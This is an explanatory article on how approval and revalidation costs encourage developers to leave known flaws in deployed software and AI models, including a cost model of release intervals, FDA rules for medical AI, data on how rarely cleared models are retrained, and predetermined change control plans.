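# Recertification costs and the incentive to leave known flaws in deployed AI models

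## How approval attaches to a version, and when delaying a fix pays

Some products need permission before anyone may sell or use them. Health regulators approve medical devices, aviation authorities approve the software in airliners, government schemes validate encryption modules, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules for AI systems. Other AI models need no permission, but changing them has a similar effect because many companies build products on them and must check that those products still work.

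A *known flaw* is a defect that the developer or operator has identified while the product is in service. Fixing it produces a new version, but the approval covers only the old one. The developer may have to repeat tests, go back to the regulator and persuade customers to install the new version. *Freezing* means keeping a version in service unchanged although a fix exists or the developer could write one. Re-approval costs may well push developers and operators towards freezing, but people may also blame those costs for flaws that would have remained anyway.

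### Why an approval covers one version

An approval rests on tests of one build of the software in one configuration. Once the build changes, the old results describe something the maker no longer ships. Certificates can be very narrow for this reason. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate the security of computer products, Windows NT earned an evaluation that held only for workstations without disks. Anderson and Fuloria give that example in *Certification and Evaluation*, a survey of what goes wrong with such schemes, and remark that the Common Criteria cope badly with products that need regular patches. They also describe the IBM 4758, the first encryption device to earn the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. The rating covered only the hardware. Anderson and other Cambridge researchers found holes in the software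 running on it that let them extract secret keys, and most of IBM's customers had not known that the certificate left the software out.

Changing an approved version takes a lot of work. Someone does an impact analysis to work out what the change could affect. Testers repeat the relevant tests and look for *regressions*, which are things that worked before the change and fail after it. A reviewer at the company or the certifier decides whether the results are good enough, and then the new version has to reach every machine that runs the old one. The rules for who must test and approve a change before release are called *change control*.

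In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that most of the expense of repairing a security flaw comes from regression risk, release scheduling, customers' upgrade cycles and backporting (making the same fix work in every older version the maker still supports), rather than from writing the fix. Sistany knows of no published breakdown of these costs and presents this as a claim for others to test.

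Ordinary code at least gives impact analysis a starting point, because a programmer who changes the function that reads dates can list the other functions that call it. The list is never quite complete. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in *Patching is Hard* (2017) that much software relies, without its developers knowing, on bugs in the underlying operating system.

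Engineers cannot draw up such a list for a neural network. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, and the same weights help produce very different outputs. Retraining the network to correct one error changes many weights at once, so it can alter unrelated answers. Regressions can appear anywhere, and researchers have measured them between successive language models. Testers therefore cannot safely limit the retest to behaviour related to the fix. It is safer to rerun the whole approval test set, though even that covers only the inputs someone thought to include. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and adding a filter or a warning around the model, but this hides the flaw without removing it.

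Repeat testing also differs by who demands it. *Recertification* means obtaining approval again from a regulator or certifier because the product has changed. *Revalidation* means repeating tests after a change to show that the product still works as required. Anyone can ask for it, and often a customer does so without any legal duty. Bellovin writes that even Microsoft cannot test its patches against every configuration or every locally written program, so careful companies run their own regression tests before installing them. He imagines a conversation at the delivery company FedEx before the ransomware attack of May 2017 hit it, when the patch that blocks the attack was already out. The security chief wants the patch installed. The information chief replies that it breaks the shipping-label software in a quarter of the stores, and that a repair will take three months because it needs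 new database software, which in turn needs changes to billing. No regulator causes this delay, so waiving regulatory review would not remove it.

### A model of the release interval

In a simple model of this trade-off, each release costs *F*, including everything from impact analysis to redeployment. The operator finds flaws at a steady rate of *r* per year, and each does harm worth *h* per year until it is fixed. The operator releases fixes in batches, every *T* years.

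Releases then cost *F*/*T* a year. To get the harm, take a single interval. During it *rT* flaws turn up, evenly spread. A flaw found on the first day waits almost the whole of *T* and a flaw found on the last day hardly waits at all, so the average wait is *T*/2. Total harm over the interval is *rT* × *h* × *T*/2, and dividing by *T* gives a yearly figure of *rhT*/2. The yearly cost is therefore

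*F*/*T* + *rhT*/2

Longer intervals save on releases and cost more in harm. Setting the derivative, −*F*/*T*² + *rh*/2, equal to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

*T* = √(2*F*/(*rh*))

A shop that pays a fixed charge for each delivery uses the same formula to decide how often to restock.

As an invented example, suppose a release costs $400,000, the operator finds 10 flaws a year, and each open flaw does $20,000 of harm a year. Then *T* = √(800,000/200,000) = 2 years, and a flaw stays open for one year on average. The table shows this case and three variations, each changing one thing.

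| Invented case | Best interval | Average wait | Flaws open on average | Release cost per year | Harm per year, to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 years | 1 year | 10 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| *F* falls to $100,000 | 1 year | 6 months | 5 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Operator bears only a quarter of the harm | 4 years | 2 years | 20 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| *r* rises to 40 a year | 1 year | 6 months | 20 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

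The interval between releases is proportional to the square root of the cost of a release, *F*. A reform that halves *F* therefore shortens the interval by only about 29%, and halving the interval requires cutting *F* to a quarter.

When the operator bears a quarter of the harm, it counts each unfixed flaw as costing $5,000 a year instead of $20,000, and releases every four years. This saves the operator money. It spends $100,000 a year on releases and bears $100,000 a year in harm, compared with a total of $250,000 a year if it released every two years. But the harm borne by everyone else doubles from $150,000 to $300,000 a year, and the total cost to society rises from $400,000 to $500,000 a year, even though nobody has been careless and approval costs the same as before.

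The model also gives a rule for when a flaw justifies an immediate release. Delaying a release by a week pushes back all later releases too, which saves a week's worth of the long-run yearly cost but adds a week of harm from every open flaw. Waiting pays only while the open flaws together do less harm per year than that long-run cost, which is √(2*Frh*), or $400,000 in the starting case. Ordinary flaws take two years to reach that total (20 flaws at $20,000 each). A single flaw that does $400,000 of harm a year reaches it as soon as the operator finds it. So does a flaw that does $200,000 of harm a year if it is found one year into the interval, when ten ordinary flaws are already open. If the operator bears only a quarter of the harm, the threshold for a flaw found just after a release doubles to $800,000 of harm a year.

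Actual policy now looks rather like this. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities fast and defer action on low-risk ones. The order sorts flaws by whether the affected machine is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the whole attack, and how much damage it would do. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, CyberScoop reported. Flaws in the lowest tier, "fix on system upgrade", which Sistany singles out, can wait for the next major upgrade or rebuild. Bellovin had reached the same conclusion in a second post, *Patching is Hard and Risky* (2017), written while criminals were using a Windows flaw known as EternalBlue. Once a flaw is under active attack, he wrote, an organisation must patch at once, without the normal testing, or find some other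 remedy. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management*, a quantitative comparison of patching rules, gives some support for combining a calendar with a severity override. It found that some rules based on a single measure, such as elapsed time or severity, are never optimal, and that no one policy suits every system.

Two of the formula's assumptions are doubtful. The first is that flaws arrive steadily, which they do not. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a model in which discoveries cluster shortly after a product's release, so the sensible intervals would be short at first and longer later. The second is that the operator can release as often as it likes, when in practice staff are limited. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats patching as a queue: if flaws arrive faster than people can check, fix, test and deploy, the backlog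 grows whatever the release schedule. That matters more now that AI systems search for flaws. Sistany cites an April 2026 report by Anthropic's red team that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Even with unlimited staff, a fourfold rise in *r* doubles the number of flaws open at any time, as the bottom row of the table shows.

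### Four reasons a flaw stays

The model was built around approval cost as the reason for leaving a known flaw in service. Approval can be slow as well as expensive. Under the Orange Book, the American security scheme that preceded the Common Criteria, an evaluation often took two to three years, according to Anderson and Fuloria, and certified products always lagged behind the commercial state of the art. A known flaw may also stay in service for three other reasons.

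People have good reason to fear regressions. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public register of vulnerabilities. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them, and 20 of those patches, about 18%, later had to be revised or withdrawn. Half of the problems were found within 17.5 days, and the slowest took 500. Beattie and colleagues proposed that administrators patch as soon as the expected cost of recovering from a bad patch, plus the cost of installing it, is no more than the expected cost of a break-in. The chance of a bad patch shrinks as other people try it, while the chance of a break-in grows, so some delay is rational. They suggested waiting ten or thirty days. Shostack, one of the team, later described ten days in *Hospital Ransomware* as the point where attack becomes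 likelier than damage from the patch, and said that to his knowledge nobody had updated the data. That description slightly overstates the finding, because the 2002 study had no usable curve for break-ins and took its ten days from a bend in the record of faulty patches. Beattie and colleagues also conceded that the advice works less well if everyone follows it, because someone has to try a patch early for its faults to be found.

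Developers sometimes judge a flaw to be minor, and security certification has a formal version of this judgement. Sistany points out that a Common Criteria evaluator can pass a product with "residual" vulnerabilities, real flaws that only an attacker above the certified level of skill and effort could exploit. Certifiers revisit such a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier. A developer can therefore avoid scrutiny until the certificate expires by leaving the product unchanged, even if the judgement behind the certificate is out of date.

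Sometimes a flaw remains because nobody is paying attention. Sistany observes that a finding someone has put off once goes back in the queue behind newer work and rarely gets a second look, so the delay becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Re-approval contributed to a delay if the fix would have shipped sooner had re-approval taken no money or time. Nobody can observe this directly, but some evidence bears on it. A finished fix awaiting a regulator's approval suggests that re-approval caused delay, while a fix that nobody wrote is much weaker evidence. Other evidence comes from how makers handle fixes to similar products that need no approval, or to the same product after the regulator has relaxed its rules. Where there is no regulator, the same test applies to customers' revalidation, but finding that revalidation delayed a fix is not a reason to change the law.

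Software fixes can be badly delayed even when nothing has to be recertified. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied four years of patching records from an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. Of 232 completed tasks, 132 ran late. The researchers counted 417 instances of nine kinds of cause. Poor coordination between teams, customers and vendors accounted for 24.9%, and late delivery of needed information for another 16.8%. Of the delays, 54% arose at deployment, often because hospitals would not accept the downtime. One browser upgrade planned to take a week took eleven months, partly because a price quotation was waiting for approval. Regulatory approval was not among the nine causes, but these were ordinary servers and not certified devices, so the study doesn't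 rule out that regulation delays fixes to medical devices.

Businesses in general also leave many known flaws unfixed. Verizon's yearly study of breaches covered 13,000 organisations and CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The data predate the boom in AI-assisted flaw-finding, and most of these organisations only had to install someone else's patch. Sistany adds figures from the security company Qualys, a partner in the study. The workload grew by 78% and teams closed a smaller share of flaws, but the typical time to close the ones they did close held at nine days.

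The four reasons overlap, because a developer who calls a flaw "minor" is partly comparing it with the price of a release. At $400,000 a release, a flaw that does $20,000 of harm a year is not worth acting on by itself. At $1,000 a release, the best interval between releases in the example would be about five weeks. A flaw filed as "low severity, deferred" may therefore have been deferred because of the cost of approval, and the only way to find out is to ask what the developer would have done if the release had been cheap.

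### Who pays and who is harmed

Economists explain certification as a response to sellers knowing more than buyers about quality. Anderson and Fuloria retell George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale, half worth $2,000 and half worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so owners of good cars refuse to sell at an average price, and soon almost all the cars on offer are bad ones priced at about $1,000. A certificate that buyers could trust would solve this problem. Under the Common Criteria, however, the vendor pays the laboratory and may choose a lenient one. Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, no matter how many security holes were later found in products it had evaluated. Cutting *F* could also weaken certification, because some of that money pays for tests that catch bad fixes. If re-approval becomes so cheap that careless vendors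 can pass, it gives buyers no information about quality.

Anderson and Fuloria argue more generally that a party guarding a system will not work hard enough if someone else pays when it fails. British banks, they argue, used the certified security of chip cards to push the cost of fraud on to merchants and customers, and card fraud rose by half in three years. The banks correspond to the operator in the model who bears a quarter of the harm. Owners of industrial plants have a stronger incentive to protect their systems, because they buy the control equipment and also suffer when a saboteur gets in. For these plants, Anderson and Fuloria recommend a certifier that looks at the product's whole life, including how the vendor receives reports of flaws, tests new releases and helps customers install them. Such a certificate would apply at least partly to the vendor's process for making changes,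 so it would not automatically exclude a new version.

Vendors and operators can also shift costs onto each other, because the vendor decides when to release a fix, the operator decides when to install it, and neither bears the full cost. *Security Patch Management: Share the Burden or Share the Damage?*, a game-theoretic study, compares their choices with those a single planner would make for both. A public body can also put pressure on the vendor by giving it a fixed period to produce a patch before disclosing the flaw. The length of that period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch, a problem that *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* addresses.

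The pressure works only on flaws that outsiders know about. Sistany notes that the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since September 2026, begin when someone actively exploits a flaw, not when the vendor finds it. A vendor can find a flaw, rate it, postpone the fix and sell the product, and the price will reflect none of this because the buyer cannot see it. Sistany proposes that buyers demand, for each release, the share of identified flaws that the vendor has fixed and a description of how thoroughly it searched for them. Without the description, a vendor could raise that share by searching less.

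*F* is hardest to fund for old products, since someone has to pay it long after the sale. In *Who Pays?* (2017), Bellovin supposes that support costs a fixed sum each year after the warranty ends, but notes that nobody knows how many years that will be. A desktop computer may last five or six years and a hospital scanner far longer, and the vendor may have gone out of business by then. He sees three ways to raise the money: make vendors pay, set up some form of insurance, or use general taxation. Without one of these, he writes, society will pay for the security failures instead.

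## Cleared medical AI and how rarely its models are retrained

Public records cover medical devices better than most AI products, because a maker that changes a device significantly has to file with the regulator again. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and now lists about 1,450, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

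FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually files a *510(k)*, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. If FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. A maker whose device is new in kind but not high-risk can file a De Novo request instead. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Nearly all medical AI has taken the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 devices up to July 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. On all three routes, FDA evaluates the device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards.

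### When a software change needs a new submission

Makers do not have to return to FDA for every change. The regulation demands a new 510(k) when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or greatly alters its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is advice and not binding law, turns that phrase into a procedure:

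1. The maker considers its own purpose. If it means to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, for instance by reducing a known risk or responding to injuries, it probably needs a new 510(k) whatever the later answers.
2. If the change only strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else, an internal record is usually enough.
3. The same goes for a change that only brings the software back to the specification FDA last cleared.
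4. The maker probably needs a new 510(k) if the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control, or if it calls for a new or different safeguard against such harm.
5. It probably needs one, too, if the change could significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job.

A maker that gets through all five without needing a submission tests the change, writes down its reasoning and keeps the record for FDA inspectors. If the test results are unexpected, it must start over. The maker must compare the new version with the one FDA last cleared rather than with its latest release, so several small changes can together require a submission. If a submission is required, the maker cannot sell the changed device until FDA clears it.

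Many bugs in ordinary software fall under the third step. One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a laboratory program that cuts a specimen's barcode short at an invalid character, which could match results to the wrong patient. The cleared specification already covered invalid characters, so the maker can fix the code and file a note. In another example, a maker improves the algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. This change needs a new 510(k) because FDA counts significant effects, good or bad.

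Retraining a model usually looks more like the heart-rhythm case. A model that misses one type of tumour may still meet the average accuracy in its specification, so teaching it to find that type changes its performance instead of restoring it. If accuracy has dropped below the cleared level because hospitals bought new scanners, the maker could argue that retraining only restores the specification, but it would still have to rule out new risks because retraining alters weights throughout the network. FDA also warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm may require a submission even when the claimed performance stays the same.

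The more a fix is supposed to help patients, the more likely it is to need review. China's rules have a similar effect. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the Chinese regulator requires a new submission for a model retrained on new data only if its performance differs by a statistically significant amount from that of the last registered version.

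The fee is modest. From October 2026 to September 2027 a 510(k) costs $28,653, or $7,163 for a small business, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. In the previous section's worked example, a release that cost only this fee would be worth making about every six months, but getting a decision would take most of that time. FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives an average of 141 days for 510(k)s received in the year to September 2025, a little over half with FDA and the rest with the companies. The radiology office, which handles most AI devices, averaged 150 days. About a fifth of all submissions took 237 days or longer, and 98 were still waiting for a decision in June 2026, so the final average will be slightly higher. None of these figures include what the maker spends collecting evidence before it files.

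### Six retrained devices out of 416

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, used FDA's public approval documents to measure how often makers return to the agency with a new version of a device. They started with the 521 approvals on FDA's AI list in October 2022 and added 46 later approvals, through July 2023, that named one of the 521 as a predicate. They grouped these 567 approvals into 416 distinct devices.

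The researchers counted an approval as an update if it named an earlier AI device as its predicate and both devices had the same manufacturer and FDA product code. Because companies file under slightly different names, the researchers matched similar names by computer and checked the resulting groups by hand. To find what had changed, they read the section of each document where the manufacturer compares the new device with the old one.

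Of the 416 devices, 101 had at least one update, but only six reported retraining on new data. Far more makers had added something they could sell:

| Reported change | Devices |
|---|---|
| New or additional prediction task | 55 |
| Changes unrelated to the model, such as a new interface | 37 |
| Model changed, with no explanation of how | 22 |
| New kind of input, such as 3D mammograms | 21 |
| New model design | 13 |
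| Retraining on new data | 6 |
| New patient group, such as children | 5 |

Some devices appear in more than one row. Even for the six devices they reported retraining, makers gave few details, and they indicated how much data they had used for only three. The maker of a prostate-scan program, for example, mentioned 400 scans, while another maker mentioned only "a larger database".

Three-quarters of the devices had no updates. For the rest, updates came a median of 17 months after the previous approval, with a range of three and a half months to six years. After adjusting for newer devices having had less time to change, Wu and colleagues estimated that 20% of devices get some kind of update within two years and about 35% within seven, while the share with reported retraining levels off at 1.7%.

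The count of six retrained devices is probably too low. If every unexplained model change involved retraining on new data, the total would rise to 28 devices, still under 7%. Some of the new tasks must also have required new training data. For example, one maker extended a fracture detector from wrists to ankles and elbows, which the model could hardly have learned to read from images of wrists. Wu and colleagues counted this as a new function, so their six are better read as makers who reported giving an existing model more data.

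The method also misses any change that a maker recorded only in its own files, because such a change produces no approval document. FDA asks makers to describe some of these earlier changes in their next 510(k), but a maker that never files again leaves no public record of them. Nobody knows how much retraining the method misses for this reason. FDA's 2017 procedure allows some changes without a new submission, although Wu and colleagues describe cleared models as "locked", meaning that any change requires one.

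These figures are out of date. FDA's list has almost tripled since October 2022, and no later study appears to have repeated the retraining count. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the AI devices cleared in 2024 relied on 141 different main predicates, 91 of them AI devices, but a predicate can be a competitor's product, so this doesn't show how often makers update their own models. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, counted 12 "Special" 510(k)s for AI devices between April and June 2026. A Special 510(k) is a shorter submission for changes to a maker's own device, and one of the 12 covered a change to a mammography model from the company Lunit. Some makers do take altered models back to FDA, but a count of 12 is little evidence of what share do.

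### Retraining at three hospitals

Wu and colleagues also tested how retraining affects a model. They chose pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest, because the FDA had cleared four programs that check X-rays for it and because large public image collections exist. They used images from Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland.

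They measured accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a random X-ray showing the condition a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

For each hospital, the researchers trained five copies of the same neural network from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. They tested this combined model at the other two hospitals, retrained it on 5,000 images from one of them, and tested it again there and at the original hospital.

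| First trained at | Retrained on images from | AUC at the new hospital | AUC at the original hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830 → 0.867 | 0.853 → 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823 → 0.835 | 0.853 → 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799 → 0.821 | 0.878 → 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782 → 0.850 | 0.878 → 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727 → 0.809 | 0.835 → 0.739 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645 → 0.883 | 0.835 → 0.691 |

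Retraining raised AUC at the new hospital by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176. The strongest evidence for updating is in the last row. The NIH model was not much better than guessing at Beth Israel, but after retraining it did as well as a model trained there from the start. A rule that kept the first version in service would have left Beth Israel's patients with a very poor detector.

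In the fourth row, the Beth Israel model improved by 0.068 at NIH but fell from 0.878 to 0.610 at Beth Israel. A maker that tested the new version only at NIH, where it was trying to fix the problem, would have seen an improvement and released that version to everyone. In five of the six pairings, the loss was larger than the gain.

A careful maker would probably see smaller losses than these. Wu and colleagues retrained on the new hospital's images alone and let every weight change. A maker could mix in images from the original hospital or hold part of the network fixed, and they acknowledge that such choices affect the outcome. Single networks that differed only in their random starting point also varied by up to 0.056 AUC, which is larger than three of the six gains, although averaging five networks reduces this noise. The experiment covered only moving a model to a new hospital, so it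 did not test the repair of a specific known flaw or the slow decline of a model that stays in one place.

### The argument over locked algorithms

The losses at the original hospitals seem to favor locking a model once FDA has cleared it. Hospitals that have checked a locked model can rely on their checks, and its mistakes on a given image at least stay the same over time. The alternative is an "adaptive" model, which keeps learning from new cases after it reaches the market.

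Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, argued that this choice misses the main risks. One is *covariate shift*, where the inputs change, perhaps because a hospital treats older patients or buys a different scanner. Another is *concept drift*, where the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, as it might when doctors redefine a disease. Either can make a model less accurate even if its weights are locked. Babic and colleagues also saw risks in letting models learn. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes their warning that subtle, often unrecognised updates can cause "large and costly mistakes". They mainly proposed continuous monitoring, with regulators and others cooperating to track how each system performs as its surroundings change.

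With monitoring, a maker would learn that its model was failing at Beth Israel, but it would still need permission to release the fix. Finding more flaws without making releases cheaper would leave more known flaws unfixed at any time. Monitoring therefore works best alongside a quicker way to approve fixes.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting a maker keep separately trained versions for different hospitals under a single clearance, which they report FDA's 510(k) rules do not allow. Separate versions would avoid the trade-off in the table, since Beth Israel could keep its old model while NIH received a new one, but someone would have to test and maintain every version.

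### How much does approval cost explain?

Wu and colleagues blame the low retraining rate partly on regulation. They write that a changed model faces most of the same regulatory burden as a new one, and that makers of medium-risk devices may prefer cautious updates that the FDA is likely to clear. Their count suggests that regulation is only part of the explanation.

The makers of 101 devices did go back to FDA, mostly to add features. They paid the fee and waited for the review because a new feature could bring in new customers. So makers could afford re-approval when they had a commercial reason for it, and better accuracy on an existing task apparently gave them less of one. A maker already filing for a new feature can also include a retrained model in the same submission without paying a second fee, yet makers reported doing so for only six of the 101 devices. Including a retrained model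 would have meant preparing more evidence, and some makers may have retrained without mentioning it, but the fee and the wait can't explain many of the other 95 cases.

Data is a more likely obstacle for them. Even if FDA waived review, a company retraining an X-ray model would need new images from hospitals, experts to label them, and computing time. Wu and colleagues list these costs alongside regulation but give no amounts, so their study doesn't show which is largest.

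Revenue is a problem too. Wu and colleagues describe a market where very few products are widely used, ways for insurers to pay for them are poorly developed, and a company with a handful of customers may be unable to afford regular maintenance. Cheaper approval would help such a company only a little. Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) that most makers have not taken up the plans under which FDA can approve some changes in advance, which also suggests that the cost of approval is not the only obstacle.

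In many cases there may have been no known flaw to fix. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that many products had been on the market for only a few years and had not yet deteriorated badly. It adds that no rule defines when a maker should retrain a model or who is responsible for noticing that it has become unreliable. According to Wu and colleagues, FDA does not require makers of 510(k) devices to monitor performance after sale. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated once in use. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that even a hospital that notices an error has no obvious way to share the information widely.

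Makers may behave differently when someone does check. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* followed a program in routine use whose developer updated the model when test results were unsatisfactory, after which the updated model had to pass a new test. The testers measured diagnostic accuracy again if the developer had changed the model's architecture, but considered this unnecessary after a simple coding fix. This is one closely observed program, so it shows that regular testing and updating can go together, but not how often they would.

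### Problems that came to light in use

Recalls are the clearest public record of known problems in cleared AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched FDA's list of AI devices against its recall database in November 2024. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of the 950 devices had been involved in 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so the flaws behind them were probably there when FDA cleared the devices.

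These recall totals do not show how long a maker knew about a problem before it acted, or whether a finished fix was waiting for clearance. A fix could have been waiting because, under FDA's guidance, a correction that changes a recalled device, rather than only restoring its original specification, may need a new 510(k).

The best-known failing model in hospitals was Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is a large supplier of electronic patient records. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 research that found the program performed much worse in a new hospital than first reported, and they use the case to show that a model nobody updates can endanger patients. But the FDA had never cleared the program, so the cost of getting it cleared again cannot explain why hospitals were still using a poor version.

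Older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms is a closer example of a regulated product kept in use despite disappointing results. Early evaluations found that it improved detection. Later studies, which Wu and colleagues also cite, found limited benefit to women, because clinicians' use of the software had changed and clinics had moved from film to digital images. In the title of a 2015 article they cite, Joshua Fenton asked whether it was time to stop paying for the software. As long as insurers paid, clinics had a reason to keep using it that was unrelated to the price of a new submission. Retraining the model would not by itself have changed how clinicians responded to its marks.

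## Change plans approved in advance for medical AI

A maker that improves a cleared model usually has to file again and wait about five months for a decision. A *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) lets the maker seek approval earlier by describing the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and later releases that follow the plan need no new submission.

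FDA proposed such plans in 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 515C covers all devices, not only those that use AI. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, FDA stressed that plans are optional. A changed device must keep its original intended use, and a 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

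Other regulators have taken up the idea. In 2023, FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA published joint principles for these plans. The EU AI Act also has an exception for changes defined in advance, but it does not specify how much detail is required. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats FDA's scheme as the most developed reference point for the law.

### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts that a plan for AI software should contain. The current edition, from August 2025, lists the same three. Like FDA's other guidance, it is not binding.

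The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. In one of its hypothetical examples, a program monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable, and the maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether they will install automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version. A plan can allow different versions at different hospitals, which is close to what Wu and colleagues wanted.

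The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. The maker sets the passing criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. For the alarm program, false alarms would have to fall significantly while *sensitivity*, the share of unstable patients it detects, stayed within a set margin of the original's. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest release, so that small losses cannot build up unnoticed. The maker may retest a failed version only after tracing the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Otherwise, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

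The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the planned tests control the risks.

A plan does not reduce the amount of testing. FDA still expects the maker to produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted, and to keep it on file. In the model of release intervals, a plan removes the fee and the cost of waiting from *F*, but not the cost of revalidation.

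### From planned change to release

When the maker has a new version, it works through these steps:

1. It checks that the description lists the change.
2. It builds and tests the new version as the protocol prescribes.
3. It records the change and the test results in its own quality files.
4. It updates the labelling, tells users and delivers the new version.
5. It monitors safety and performance after the release.

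The labelling should tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and how well the device now performs. FDA also asks makers to consider whether users can decline an update and when the maker would return devices to an earlier version.

If a change is not in the plan, the ordinary rules for software changes apply. If the plan lists the change but the maker departs from the protocol, the maker probably needs a new submission. These limits are legally enforceable even though the guidance is not. A device that deviates from its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can have it seized or seek an injunction.

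FDA's hypothetical examples show where the boundary lies:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion analysis | Adding phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling to patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a condition on which data had been scarce | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
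| Shoulder ultrasound | Retraining to detect abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better results in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Retraining, and adding X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. If doctors can't settle the diagnosis from scans, they may have to order a risky surgical biopsy. The FDA received the original De Novo request in June 2022 and granted it in January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*.

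*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Imvaria used a PCCP to move to a second version of its device. FDA's records suggest that the plan was added after the original authorisation, although the paper describes it as part of that authorisation. The company summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)* describes a later 510(k) that added a plan to the existing device. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received the submission on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November, 130 days later.

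A submission for the new version itself might have taken about as long, since radiology devices averaged 150 days. Imvaria probably saved little time on this update unless it developed the second version while FDA was reviewing the plan. It would save more time on the next update.

Version 1 uses a neural network that analyzes only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second network, which combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath). The software merges the two networks' results, and uses version 1 if any of the extra information is missing. The plan therefore covers more than retraining. According to Innolitics, it allows changes to the model's design, training data and types of input, as long as performance is not inferior.

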